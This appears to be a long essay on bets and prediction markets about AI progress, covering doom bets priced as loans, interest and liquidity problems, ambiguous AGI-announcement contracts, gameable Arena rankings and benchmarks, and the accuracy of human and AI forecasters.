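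Offers that nobody accepts are much more common than bets. In 2024 Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. Gary Marcus writes in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* that he proposed a bet and an investor raised the offer to $10 million. Musk does not appear to have accepted. The writer Freddie deBoer explains why he makes such offers in the subtitle of *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, where he calls a wager "the only way to get anybody to take skepticism seriously anymore".

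### What the loser learned

Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023 and Besiroglu on 23 December 2023, more than two years before the first deadline. Later results supported their concessions. Before 2026, models met two of the seven conditions by scoring above 90% on MATH and reaching the gold-medal standard on olympiad problems.

Barnett had begun to doubt his position a few months after making the offer, when a new model did unexpectedly well on MATH. He then downloaded the problems for the first time and found that many of them, 80% by his later estimate, needed only routine calculation. The earlier best score of 6.9%, which had made the test look hard, came from a version of GPT-2, a small and already outdated model. Other items had flaws too. Random guessing gets 25% on MMLU, and some incorrect programs could pass the APPS tests. Computing power for training had been doubling every six months,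 and he would lose the hardware item if that continued for a few years. Only the prediction about the dishwashing robot still seemed sound to him.

Barnett and his critics drew different conclusions from his loss. One reader argued that the bet had been a test of short timelines and that losing it so early should move Barnett most of the way to them. Barnett said he had mainly learned that the benchmarks were easy. His median date for AI that does very well on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025. His median date for AI that radically transforms human life had moved from about 2070 to 2047, and remained later because regulation, war and other obstacles could still delay it. Both positions are reasonable because the bet gave direct evidence about benchmark scores, and the two sides already disagreed about how much those scores matter for AGI.

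### Betting on the end of the world

Another reader asked Barnett and Besiroglu what a winner would gain, since nobody would care about the bet once AGI had arrived. One solution is to bet on earlier signs of AGI, as Barnett and Besiroglu did. A bet on human extinction has a worse problem, because if the pessimist is right, nobody will be left to pay or collect.

Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects AI to kill everyone, found a way around this in 2017. Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* gives the terms. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 up front, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. The pessimist is paid first, so he can spend the money before the catastrophe he expects. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface at the deadline, whatever else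 has happened. If either man dies before then, his claim or debt passes to his heirs, although Yudkowsky's heir has to pay only after inheriting more than $200 from him.

Whether Yudkowsky should expect to gain depends on his probability of doom, p, and on how much less he values money in 2030 than money now. Suppose he values a dollar r per cent less for each year he has to wait, even if he is sure to be alive to spend it. A payment of $200 in 13 years then costs him 200 / (1 + r)¹³ in today's terms, and he expects to make it with probability 1 − p. He breaks even when

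100 = (1 − p) × 200 / (1 + r)¹³

which gives p = 1 − (1 + r)¹³ / 2. If r is zero, he needs a 50% chance of doom. At 2% a year he needs 35%, and at 5% he needs only 6%.

Caplan has since made a second bet on nearly the same terms (Caplan 2026, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*). He paid Greg Colburn $250 and will get back $500, adjusted for inflation, on 1 January 2030. This is presumably the Greg Colbourn who made a larger bet in 2024 with Vasco Grilo, a donor to animal charities. Grilo transferred €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, and Colbourn owes €20,000, adjusted for inflation, in January 2028 (Grilo 2024, *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*). Paying back double is harder for the pessimist to justify when the wait is shorter.

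| Bet | Years until repayment | Real interest rate if humanity survives | Break-even p at r = 0% | at r = 2% | at r = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky | 13 | 5.5% | 50% | 35% | 6% |
| Grilo and Colbourn | 3.7 | 21% | 50% | 46% | 40% |
| Caplan and Colburn | under 4 | over 18% | 50% | 46% or more | 39% or more |

All three debts are still outstanding. Someone who put the chance of extinction before the deadline at 10% should have refused the two shorter bets at any of these values of r. The Caplan and Yudkowsky bet would have been worth taking if r was 5% a year, but not if it was 2% or zero.

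### Mostly a loan

Money now in return for more money later is a loan. iter.ca's *Loans are bets on doom* gives the example of receiving $100 now and paying back $200 in ten years, which is the same as borrowing at 7.18% a year with all the interest due at the end. If the $200 is due after 13 years, the rate is about 5.5%. Caplan said at the time that he saw his bet primarily as a bet that real interest rates would stay below that figure.

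If he was going to save the $100 anyway, he should prefer the bet at any probability of doom short of certainty, provided Yudkowsky pays. If the world survives, a safe investment at 2% would give him about $129 in 2030, while the bet gives him $200. If the world ends, both are worthless to him.

The same applies to Yudkowsky if he can borrow elsewhere. At a real rate of 5%, he would owe a bank $189 in 2030, so a bank loan is cheaper than Caplan's offer whether or not the world ends. The break-even probabilities above compare the bet with doing nothing, but a pessimist with access to cheap credit would do better to borrow from the bank first. Few banks will lend for 13 years without security or interim payments, so a pessimist who accepts an offer like Caplan's may have done so only because no bank would lend on better terms.

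A fairly priced doom loan would also look ordinary. Suppose a lender wants a 2% real return, and a borrower sees a 10% chance of extinction within four years and also discounts at 2%. The borrower breaks even by repaying $120 on each $100 after four years, a real rate of 4.7%. Rates on ordinary loans vary by more than this 2.7-point difference because some borrowers are less reliable than others, so an observer could not tell from the rate how worried the borrower was about extinction.

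### Will the pessimist pay?

A pessimist who really expects the world to end should spend the optimist's money before it does. The optimist can foresee that the pessimist will then have nothing left to repay with if the world survives.

Grilo considered this risk when he made his bet. He puts the annual risk of human extinction at one in ten million, so he did not worry about the world ending. He could otherwise have invested in global shares, which he expected to return 5% a year after inflation, or 20% over the period. Since the bet would return 100% if Colbourn paid in full, it was worth making if Grilo expected to receive at least 60% of what Colbourn would owe. He expected about 90%.

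Several people who wanted the same bet with Colbourn asked for security. He looked into using his house, but was told a court would probably not enforce the contract. He could have put money in escrow, but then he couldn't have used it. A commenter said he would do better to give PauseAI his own money than to borrow the same amount by locking up twice as much. iter.ca recommends using land as security, because the borrower can live on it until the deadline and the lender can take it afterwards. Mortgages with a large final payment already work this way, though fewer banks have offered them since the 2008 financial crisis.

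Colbourn can't get an ordinary bank loan because he has no stable income. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10%, which is much cheaper than the bet. He said he bet partly because he saw around a 50% chance that he would never have to repay, and because he expected his investments to more than double if humanity survived. He also thought that money for PauseAI in 2024 would do far more good than twice as much in 2028. That belief alone would justify the bet, even with no chance of extinction, because he valued each euro now at more than two euros later.

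But his main motive was to show publicly that he meant what he said. One commenter objected that if people make losing bets for publicity, bets become worse evidence of what people believe. Another replied that the long discussion under the post suggested the publicity had worked. Both may be right, since a bet can draw attention to a belief without showing how strongly the bettor holds it.

Few pessimists have accepted such terms. *Betting on bad futures* proposed a similar arrangement years earlier, but when its author offered it to colleagues who feared that the world would end later that year, they all refused. Caplan waited nine years for a second taker. He argues that people who took their own pessimism seriously would borrow heavily to enjoy their final years. This is true only of people who are nearly certain of doom. Someone who borrowed this way because they saw a 20% chance of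 extinction would be ruined in the other 80% of cases. Defaulting would also damage their reputation and whatever cause they hoped to help, which is why Colbourn said he intended to pay even if he thought doom was 90% likely.

### Tickets to a refuge

Robin Hanson, who designed the automated market maker, has suggested betting on catastrophe by trading places in a refuge. Money and shares lose their value in a disaster that kills nearly everyone, but a place in a refuge that might keep people alive becomes extremely valuable. A worried person could buy a place from a sceptic, who would keep the money. Neither would have to collect from the other afterwards, though the buyer would still depend on the refuge's operator to let them in.

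The ticket's price would depend on the probability of disaster, how much buyers value survival, and how likely they think the shelter is to work. Suppose someone would pay $1 million to be sure of surviving if a disaster struck, and thinks the shelter has a 50% chance of working. If they will pay at most $5,000 for a ticket, they put the chance of disaster at 1%. If they think the shelter has only a 10% chance of working, the same $5,000 implies 5%. Comparing tickets could remove some of this uncertainty. If one ticket to a shelter is valid only in a pandemic and another only in a nuclear war, and the shelter works equally well in both, the ratio of their prices gives the ratio of the two probabilities.

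Betting through shelter tickets would work for disasters that leave some survivors. In the outcome Yudkowsky fears, no biological humans remain on the Earth's surface, and an AI capable of that could presumably get into a shelter too. A buyer who expected the shelter to fail would pay nothing for a ticket, however likely they thought the disaster was.

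## Why are the most important AI outcomes hard to trade?

The most important AI outcomes are hard to trade because they are distant and hard to define, and strangers on an exchange want compensation for waiting and a clear idea of what counts as winning. People who bet privately on AI choose their opponents, and some have made allowances that strangers won't, such as accepting a four-year wait or letting the other side act as judge.

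### What it costs to wait

Suppose that in late November 2026 a trader is 80% sure that AI will reach some milestone before January 2031, and that a Yes contract pays $1 at the deadline if it does. The trader expects the contract to pay 80 cents on average. But 68 cents in bonds at 4% a year would grow to 80 cents over those 4.1 years, so the trader shouldn't pay more than 68 cents.

The delay also discourages the trader from betting against the milestone. A No contract has a 20% chance of paying $1, which is worth about 17 cents today, so the trader would buy No only if Yes cost 83 cents or more. The trader does nothing when Yes costs between 68 and 83 cents. If everyone in the market shared the 80% estimate, the price could be anywhere in that range and nobody would have a reason to correct it.

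In general, a trader who thinks Yes has probability p buys Yes at prices below p × d and buys No when Yes costs more than 1 − (1 − p) × d, where d is today's value of $1 paid at the deadline (about 85 cents here). The gap between those prices is 1 − d, or about 15 cents, whatever the trader believes.

Waiting also keeps small disagreements from leading to trades. If two traders together put in $1 today, the winner collects $1 in 2031. The same dollar in bonds would have grown to $1.17 by then, so both traders can expect to beat bonds only if their probability estimates differ by more than 17 percentage points. Waiting also distorts the prices of unlikely events. Someone who is certain that an event won't happen before 2031 still has no reason to bet against it while Yes costs less than 15 cents, because No then costs more than 85 cents and returns less than a bond. A long-dated contract can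 therefore trade well above anyone's estimate of the event's probability.

Kalshi has contracts on whether any company will announce AGI before the start of 2029, 2030 or 2031, and Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* reproduces their rules. If Kalshi pays Yes holders as soon as a company makes the announcement, only No holders have to wait for the deadline. In the example above, if the trader expects the announcement to come after two years on average, Yes is worth 74 cents instead of 68, but the upper limit stays at 83. The 2031 contract was priced at 73% in Solflare's undated copy. With four years left, a trader who put the chance at 68% would gain nothing by betting against that price.

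Empiricrafting points out that traders need to earn at least the risk-free interest rate on long contracts. An exchange can arrange this by paying interest on open positions. Kalshi began doing so in 2024, initially at about 4% a year, and Polymarket began paying 4% on selected long-dated markets in 2025. Either exchange can change its rate. If an exchange paid 3% while bonds paid 4%, the range in the example would shrink from 15 cents to about 4 cents.

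But some of the people with the strongest views on AI expect to earn far more than 4% elsewhere. Greg Colbourn, who borrowed from a sceptic in 2024, expected his investments to more than double by 2028 if humanity survived. A trader who can earn 15% a year should pay only 45 cents for a contract they think is 80% likely to pay out in 2031. The price would then understate optimists' confidence. Interest rates might also rise. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) cites economists who argue that rates after inflation should rise if AI is about to bring explosive growth. Tying up money in a contract would then cost more just as more people came to expect the milestone.

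### Too little money to be worth the research

Polymarket's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI ends this December, so traders lose little by waiting for it to pay out, yet few people trade it. Struct's *openai announces it has achieved agi before 2027* lists 504 traders and 3,371 transactions totaling $78,000 by June. The average transaction was about $23, and total fees were $71. By contrast, in January Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reported $686,000 in a single Polymarket market on how many times Elon Musk would tweet that week.

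An informed trader can't earn much in a market that small. Suppose an analyst spends a month studying OpenAI and concludes that an announcement has a 5% chance, while the price is 12 cents. The analyst can buy No at 88 cents and expect to make 7 cents per contract. Struct put the money available to trade against at $9,139. Even if all of it were on offer at 88 cents, the analyst could buy only about 10,400 contracts, for an expected profit of about $730, less about $210 in lost interest by the end of the year. In practice, some of that money would be on the wrong side of the market or available only at worse prices. That is too little to justify a month's research, so the price could stay at 12 cents even if it was badly wrong.

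Thin trading also affects contracts on specific Arena scores. Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* shows a contract on a score of 1,700 priced at 8.5% as of an unstated date in 2026. To reach that score, a model would have to win 72% of votes against the model that led in late November. Someone who thought this impossible could buy No at about 91.5 cents, but with only about $5,000 available to trade against, they could make at most about $460. Traders had exchanged $38 in the previous 24 hours across all five Arena-score contracts on the page.

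People who post offers also risk that a better-informed trader will accept only the mispriced ones. Such a trader might well exist on a question about OpenAI's next announcement. People who post offers protect themselves by keeping them small and at prices far from their own estimates, which makes trading more expensive for everyone else. Sports markets can function despite this because many people bet on their team for fun and lose money to professionals.

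### Paying people to trade

Empiricrafting calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, since traders want a market that already has many other traders. It proposes that AI companies, other big technology firms and philanthropists pay to get the markets started. A sponsor can offer to buy and sell contracts itself, at the risk of being left with a large losing position, or it can pay other people to post offers that narrow the gap between bid and ask. Polymarket already lets sponsors pay for such offers, and Kalshi may soon do the same.

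Empiricrafting leaves open how much sponsorship would be enough, but Hanson's automated market maker gives a rough idea. Suppose a sponsor opens the OpenAI contract at 12 cents and wants the analyst, who puts the probability at 5%, to expect a $10,000 profit for correcting the price. The sponsor would have to set b, which controls the size of the stakes, at about $346,000. The sponsor could then lose up to about $733,000, if traders became sure of the announcement before OpenAI made it. By the analyst's estimate, though, the sponsor's expected loss is $10,000, the same as the analyst's expected profit.

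The analyst also needs a lot of money. Moving the price from 12 cents to 5 takes about $303,000, all of which the analyst would lose in one case out of 20. The lost interest on that sum over seven months is about $7,000, so most of the expected profit would just compensate the analyst for waiting. Correcting a price in the middle of the range takes much less money. An analyst who moved a price from 50 cents to 70 could expect to make $10,000 on a stake of about $62,000. Sponsors would therefore get more for their money on questions priced near the middle than on unlikely outcomes, even if the unlikely outcomes matter more.

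One reader who trades these contracts warned in the comments on the essay that a few large sponsors with similar views could produce a busy market with a precise price and no new information. This problem is serious if sponsors buy and sell for themselves, but less so if they pay other people to post offers, because those traders choose the prices and risk their own money. Paying traders this way also answers the essay's complaint that economists in a paid survey on AI's effects had nothing at stake if they were wrong.

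### What counts as achieving AGI

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and said it marked the beginning of the "AGI era", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, predicted that people would look back and date the creation of AGI to about this time. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes him as adding, "I think it might be about this model". Within days Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, also said that AGI had arrived.

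A trader holding Yes might have expected to collect, because Polymarket's rule requires OpenAI or an official representative to announce that it "has created" AGI, and Brockman represents OpenAI. But he was guessing what people would conclude in a few years, and the start of an "AGI era" isn't the same as the creation of an AGI. The exchange had apparently not treated either statement as enough, since on 7 September the headline of Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Saya AGI Has Arrived* (2026) still referred to what bettors thought OpenAI would announce before 2027.

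Kalshi's rule for any company leaves less room for argument, because the company must state explicitly that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI. Phrases such as "AGI-level" and "near-AGI" don't count, and by the same logic neither should "AGI era". Huang's claims would be harder to classify. In March he had told the podcaster Lex Fridman "I think we've achieved AGI", and Kalshi would have had to decide whether "we" meant Nvidia or the industry, and whether a podcast interview counts as an official announcement.

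Jacobs (2026) explains in *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise* that Huang was also answering a question about one particular definition of AGI. Fridman had defined it as a system that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. Huang pointed out that Fridman hadn't required the company to last, and then said there was no chance that 100,000 AI agents could build Nvidia. He would presumably have answered differently under a stricter definition, but Kalshi's rule doesn't define AGI.

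Even with a precise rule, the contract isn't a good measure of AGI, because one company might announce AGI early to impress investors, while another might avoid the word so as not to trigger a clause in a commercial agreement. Jacobs notes that the term has shaped agreements worth billions between companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft. Traders have to forecast these commercial decisions as well as the technology.

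In April, Kalshi traders put the chance that OpenAI would announce AGI before 2030 at 44%, according to Solflare. Solflare's undated copy of a similar contract, which covers an announcement by any company, shows a price of 71% for the same deadline. Some of the difference may be due to timing. But the second contract also pays if a much less careful company makes the claim, provided that at least two of the listed news organisations have covered its finances or business. A company with little reputation to lose could settle the contract by announcing AGI, whatever it had built.

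### How exchanges deal with unclear wording

Exchanges have sometimes disagreed about whether an event matched a contract's wording. Before the Super Bowl in February 2026, traders exchanged about $57 million on Kalshi and Polymarket over who would perform at half-time. The rapper Cardi B danced on stage and mouthed the lyrics, but she had no microphone. According to the law firm Steptoe, Polymarket counted this as a performance and paid Yes, while Kalshi found it unclear whether she had sung, and its rules excluded dancing without singing or playing an instrument. Kalshi stopped trading and paid both sides at the last price, 26 cents for Yes and 74 cents for No.

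One Kalshi trader complained to the CFTC and asked for about $3,700. The regulator replied that exchanges write their own rulebooks. If OpenAI's chief executive made a statement as ambiguous as Brockman's but closer to meeting the contracts' terms, the two exchanges could again settle the question differently, and a trader who had bought Yes on one and No on the other could lose both bets.

Kalshi can also interpret its contracts very literally. In January 2026 it settled as No a contract on whether a Netflix executive would say "Warner Bros" on an earnings call, because the executive had said "Warner Brothers", according to The Paypers' *Kalshi builds internal AI agent for its contracts*. Traders can learn to expect this, but the price of a contract on an AGI announcement then partly reflects the odds that a spokesperson will choose one phrase over another.

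Kalshi uses an AI agent called Harrison, built on Anthropic's model Claude, to find such problems before trading starts. Harrison looks for ambiguities in draft contracts, and users can earn a bounty for pointing out flaws. Harrison also helps check results by comparing its own answer with those of two employees, who each determine the outcome. Anthropic is one of the companies that people bet on most, so an Anthropic model is helping to check contracts on Anthropic's success. The two employees limit the risk of bias, but a trader who lost money on a close decision might still doubt the result.

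Better drafting can remove ambiguity from a contract's wording, but it can't show whether a system can do what an announcement claims. An exchange needs a measurement for that.

### Rankings that companies can influence

Companies can influence their models' Arena scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues (2025) analysed about two million Arena comparisons from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They also used the site to identify models that companies were testing under false names. Arena had let a few large companies test several private versions of a model and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

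When a company tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best score, that score tends to be too high, even if all the versions are equally good. If each score has a standard error of 10 points, the best of 27 equal versions will score about 20 points too high on average. On 24 November, Arena's top two models were only 11 points apart.

The study found that access to data gave some companies a second advantage. Google and OpenAI together had received an estimated 40% of all the data Arena collected, while 83 models that anyone can download had received about 30% combined. Companies can use this data to train models on the kinds of questions Arena's users ask. When the researchers did this with a model of their own, they more than doubled its win rate on a test made from Arena questions. Arena's operators disputed several of the findings. New votes after a model's release should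 gradually correct a lucky score, but they won't correct a high score that comes from training the model to please Arena's voters without making it more useful elsewhere.

This is a smaller problem for traders than for people who want to know which model is best. A trader who knows that a company is good at Arena can bet on it. But a reader would be wrong to take a 97% price for Google as strong evidence that Google has the most capable model, even if the price is exactly right.

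Traders could also try to change the score. Voters see the answers without names, but someone who recognised a model's style could vote for it every time. If a new model has won half of its 5,000 votes against opponents of equal strength, about 165 extra wins would raise its win rate to 51.6%, which is worth 11 points. Arena picks the pairs at random, so a trader might need thousands of attempts to be shown the model that often, and Arena could discard suspicious votes. Still, when tens of millions of dollars depend on a monthly ranking, some people will think it worth trying.

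Contracts on a specific score are also vulnerable to changes in Arena's scale. The formula that turns Arena scores into win rates uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 100 points to every model's score would not change any predicted win rate, so Arena has to fix the scale by convention. If it chose a new convention, a contract on reaching 1,550 could pay out without any improvement in the models, while a contract on which company leads would be unaffected. If Arena closed for good, the score contracts on Accrue would settle at No, so anyone who buys Yes is also betting that Arena stays open.

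### Tests that stop working

A contract on a test with fixed questions would measure progress more directly than one on a ranking. Empiricrafting suggests ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments designed to measure how quickly an AI system learns new skills. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it, using a harness (the software that manages what a model remembers and does) with features that other developers couldn't use. With a neutral harness it scored 62.7%, Live Science reports.

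If a contract had paid out on any model scoring above 90% on ARC-AGI-3 before 2027, Yes holders would have pointed to the first score and No holders to the second. Unless the rule specified the harness, the exchange would have had to choose between the two scores, as Kalshi and Polymarket had to choose with Cardi B. Someone drafting the rule in early 2026 might not have known that there would be two harnesses.

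Even if everyone had accepted the higher score, the contract would have stopped being useful. Once a model gets the top score on a test, every contract on a lower score pays out, and there is no higher score to bet on, although AI may keep improving. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, has also said that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, because its puzzles leave out much of the complexity of the real world. An exchange can list a new contract on a harder test, but traders who want to bet on AI in 2031 would have to guess which tests will still be hard then. If models master the chosen test in 2027, the bet will cover one year of progress instead of four.

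Test writers can postpone saturation by changing the questions, as LiveBench does. But then a score of 80% may be harder or easier to reach next year than this year, so a contract on reaching a fixed score becomes harder to interpret. Contracts on who leads are less sensitive to this, which may be one reason the exchanges prefer them.

A test's answer key can also contain errors. In July 2025, FutureHouse, a nonprofit research lab, estimated that published research contradicted about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions published earlier that year. On such questions, a model that always gave the correct answer would score about 71%. A contract on a score of 80% would then pay only if a model reproduced some of the mistakes, perhaps because it had seen the answer key. If the test's creators corrected the key while the contract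 was open, the score could jump without any change in the model, and the exchange would have to decide which version counted.

### What a workable contract needs

Empiricrafting proposes four requirements for a contract: verifiability, stability, attention and robustness to gaming. It suggests using employment and wage figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes annual estimates for about 830 occupations.

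A contract is verifiable if anyone can check its outcome. A contract on whether AI will have caused sales of Cheerios to double by 2030 is not verifiable, because nobody can observe what sales would have been without AI. A contract on whether employment in a stated occupation falls below a stated number is verifiable. It would pay a translator who lost work in a recession as well as one who lost it to AI, so its price wouldn't isolate the effect of AI. That broader coverage is an advantage for someone who wants insurance against losing income. Empiricrafting also calls for contracts on what AI systems can do, so that people can compare the two sets of prices. If traders expected rapid progress in capabilities but little change in employment, they would be predicting slow adoption.

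Stability means that the source keeps publishing the figure and measuring it the same way until the contract ends. Empiricrafting rules out anything that depends on one company's voluntary disclosures, which would exclude announcements of AGI. Official statistics are much more stable, but the Bureau combines three years of survey responses in each annual estimate for an occupation. A sudden collapse in employment would therefore appear only gradually, and traders who correctly predicted it could still lose.

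A contract is hard to game if traders can't easily change its outcome. Someone with a few million dollars could distort one product's sales or a small firm's headcount, but not national employment in a major occupation. Contracts on broad categories are therefore harder to game, but a student choosing a career needs forecasts about more specific kinds of work.

Attention means that enough people care about the question to trade it. Contracts on unemployment have so far not attracted enough attention, although sponsors could fix that, according to Empiricrafting. Contracts on the top Arena model attract plenty, despite their weaknesses as a measure.

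The proposed employment contracts would run for one, two and five years. At 4% interest, and if the exchange pays nothing on deposits, traders have no reason to correct prices within a range about 4 cents wide for the one-year contract, 8 cents for the two-year and 18 cents for the five-year. Retraining a bookkeeper takes years, so people planning it would depend most on the five-year price, the least precise of the three.

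## Do AI markets forecast well, and do they change what people believe?

A price that may be a few cents off can still be a useful forecast if events priced at 70 cents happen about 70% of the time. Checking this requires many settled contracts, and the biggest questions about AI have produced almost none. Most of the evidence on accuracy therefore comes from other subjects or from forecasts that nobody bet on.

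### How to score a forecast

A forecaster is calibrated if the events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. The Brier score of a single forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting Yes as 1 and No as 0, so lower scores are better. For example, a forecast of a 12% chance that OpenAI will announce AGI this year scores 0.014 if it doesn't and 0.774 if it does. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

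Like the logarithmic rule behind Hanson's market maker, the Brier score rewards honest reports, a property that Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, call "strictly proper". Suppose someone believes an event has probability q but reports p. Their expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on the report, so the total is lowest when p = q. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% expects to score 0.21 by reporting 70% and 0.25 by reporting 90%.

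A well-calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. Suppose four companies finish top of Arena equally often. A forecaster who gives each of them 25% every month is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help predict which company will lead in a given month. Their Brier score averages 0.19 per contract (lower is better). A second forecaster picks a favourite each month, giving it 70% and the others 10% each, and the favourite wins 70% of the time. This forecaster is also calibrated but averages 0.12. Scores also depend on how hard the questions are, so comparing two forecasters is fair only if they answered similar questions.

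### Does more trading make prices more accurate?

Asterisk's analysis began with about 194,000 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket, mostly from January 2024 to early March 2026. Its author removed categories he considered useless, including sports, cryptocurrency prices and entertainment, which left 13,500 markets. He then used his own company's AI tools to select those that could help someone monitor a risk, interpret the news, plan around a policy, check a leader's claims or learn something new. Of the 6,797 selected, 5,703 had settled, and he compared their prices 7, 30 and 90 days before settlement with the outcomes.

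Among markets that lasted 90 days or more, about a quarter of the sample, those with more trading were more accurate. He found no statistically significant relationship among shorter markets. He suggests that the busiest short markets may attract poorly informed people who bet for entertainment, or that a few people may account for most of the money in them. The potentially useful markets as a group became more accurate until early 2025 and haven't improved since.

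This is discouraging for AI markets. The busiest ones are about who will lead Arena at the end of the month, and they presumably belong to the shorter group, in which heavy trading was not associated with better forecasts. Contracts on AGI last long enough for volume to matter, but few people trade them. The relationship between volume and accuracy may also not be causal, because questions that attract a lot of money could be easier to forecast for other reasons.

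The author found a few dozen markets on AI, with about $25 million in trading. DeFi Rate reports $36.3 million for a single Polymarket market on the top model in December 2025, so he presumably left some markets out or counted volume differently. He concluded that the AI markets were too poor in quality to help a company choose a supplier or a policymaker choose a regulation. His main objections are that weekly questions cover too short a time and that Arena is a bad measure of quality. Both are criticisms of the questions, so prices could forecast Arena's rankings very well and still be useless to those companies and policymakers.

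He runs FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, and he used to be chief technology officer of Metaculus. He expects people to get forecasts from chatbots instead of exchanges, which would benefit his company. Readers can easily check his volume figures against the exchanges' records, but the accuracy results for useful markets depend on his judgement of which markets are useful, and that is harder to verify.

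Evidence from markets on other subjects is mixed. Diercks and colleagues (cited in Galanis) found that Kalshi's markets forecast US inflation and economic growth at least as well as professionals do. Political markets have a weaker record. The Intercept (2025) describes a study which found that Kalshi's political markets beat chance 78% of the time and Polymarket's 67% in the last five weeks of the 2024 presidential campaign. Inflation figures come out every month, so traders quickly learn whether their methods work, but traders forecasting AGI get no such feedback.

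### Forecasts that nobody bet on

Unpaid forecasters can answer long-term questions without tying up money for years, and their answers about AI differ widely. Lee (2026) compares several in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. The investor Nathan Benaich ended his *State of AI Report* in October with nine predictions for the next 12 months, the last of which was "AGI 2027". The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, surveyed its panel of experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) in April and May, and their median date for AGI was 2050.

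Some of this gap comes from definitions. The panel's AGI must outperform a top-10% expert in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. Benaich didn't define AGI. He grades his own predictions, and counts one with several conditions as correct only if all of them come true. He marked two of last year's ten correct, five partly correct and three wrong. But "AGI 2027" has no probability or test, so nobody can give it a Brier score, and people will probably disagree about whether it came true.

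The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes detailed forecasts of AI progress, predicts when a more specific milestone will arrive. This is the "superhuman AI researcher", reached roughly when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The group's most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all of them now think it will probably happen during 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

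They changed their forecasts because of one estimate from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and his co-authors warn that they wrote quickly and may have made modelling errors, although they doubt these would change the conclusion. If METR revised its estimate towards the bottom of its range, their dates could move back just as quickly.

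According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. It cites a forecast from this summer that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, a famous mathematical problem with a million-dollar prize, this year. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute disagree about what the misses mean. One explanation is that the misses share a single cause. If five unrelated events each had a 5% chance, all five would happen about once in 3.2 million tries. But if all five depended on whether AI progressed faster than expected, they could all happen together one time in 20.

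The other explanation is that the usual method doesn't work for AI. Good forecasters normally start from how often similar things have happened and adjust a little. On AI, people who reasoned from a big idea, such as the steady gains from training models with more computing power, have done better. If the misses were one piece of bad luck, the panel's date of 2050 needs little correction, but if the method is wrong, the date is probably much too late.

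### Distant events can barely be scored

Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance by 2030, another gives it 10%, and an observer trusts them equally. If AGI doesn't arrive by then, the observer should favour the sceptic, but only by 60 to 40, since both thought that outcome was more likely than not. If it does arrive, the observer should favour the optimist by 80 to 20. Either way, the observer waits years for one result and learns little about what either forecaster expects for 2050.

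Setting a series of deadlines allows some forecasts to be scored sooner. Kalshi's contracts on an announcement of AGI by OpenAI have separate prices for 2027, 2028 and 2030, so the first will be scored in January. But scores on near deadlines only show who forecasts well over short periods. Most research on forecasting covers periods of under a year, because researchers don't want to wait longer for results. In one of the better-known results, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. Astral Codex Ten mentions a single study of 25-year forecasts.

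### AI forecasters

AI systems can now forecast about as well as the best people, at least on short-term questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimates that in July the best AI systems would have scored about 31 points on Metaculus's scale, against 36 for its professional forecasters. The estimate extrapolates from the scores of ordinary chatbots and adds nine months of progress to account for specialised software that guides a chatbot through its research. At the recent rate of 0.9 points a month, AI would have caught up about six months later.

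It may have taken less. Metaculus runs a seasonal tournament in which people and AI systems forecast about 50 events. People took the first two places in spring, and Metaculus users put the chance of an AI winning in summer at 15%. Hindustan Times reports that an AI won on 5 September and that other AIs came second and fifth. Luck matters a lot over 50 questions, so one win doesn't prove that AI forecasts better than people. But a July analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute, using a larger and regularly updated set of questions, found that AI forecasts as well as superforecasters.

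Some of these systems trade. A developer at Preseen, a forecasting start-up, turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months. That was the sixth-best return in the exchange's history, so it's a poor guide to what other bots earn. FutureSearch's $100,000 portfolio on Kalshi has gained 6% since June. Still, the developer could not have made so much from $35 unless many of Kalshi's prices had been wrong. He told Astral Codex Ten that he couldn't do it again, because his AI had already taken the easy profits and now had to compete with similar systems. If so, Kalshi's prices should have become more accurate.

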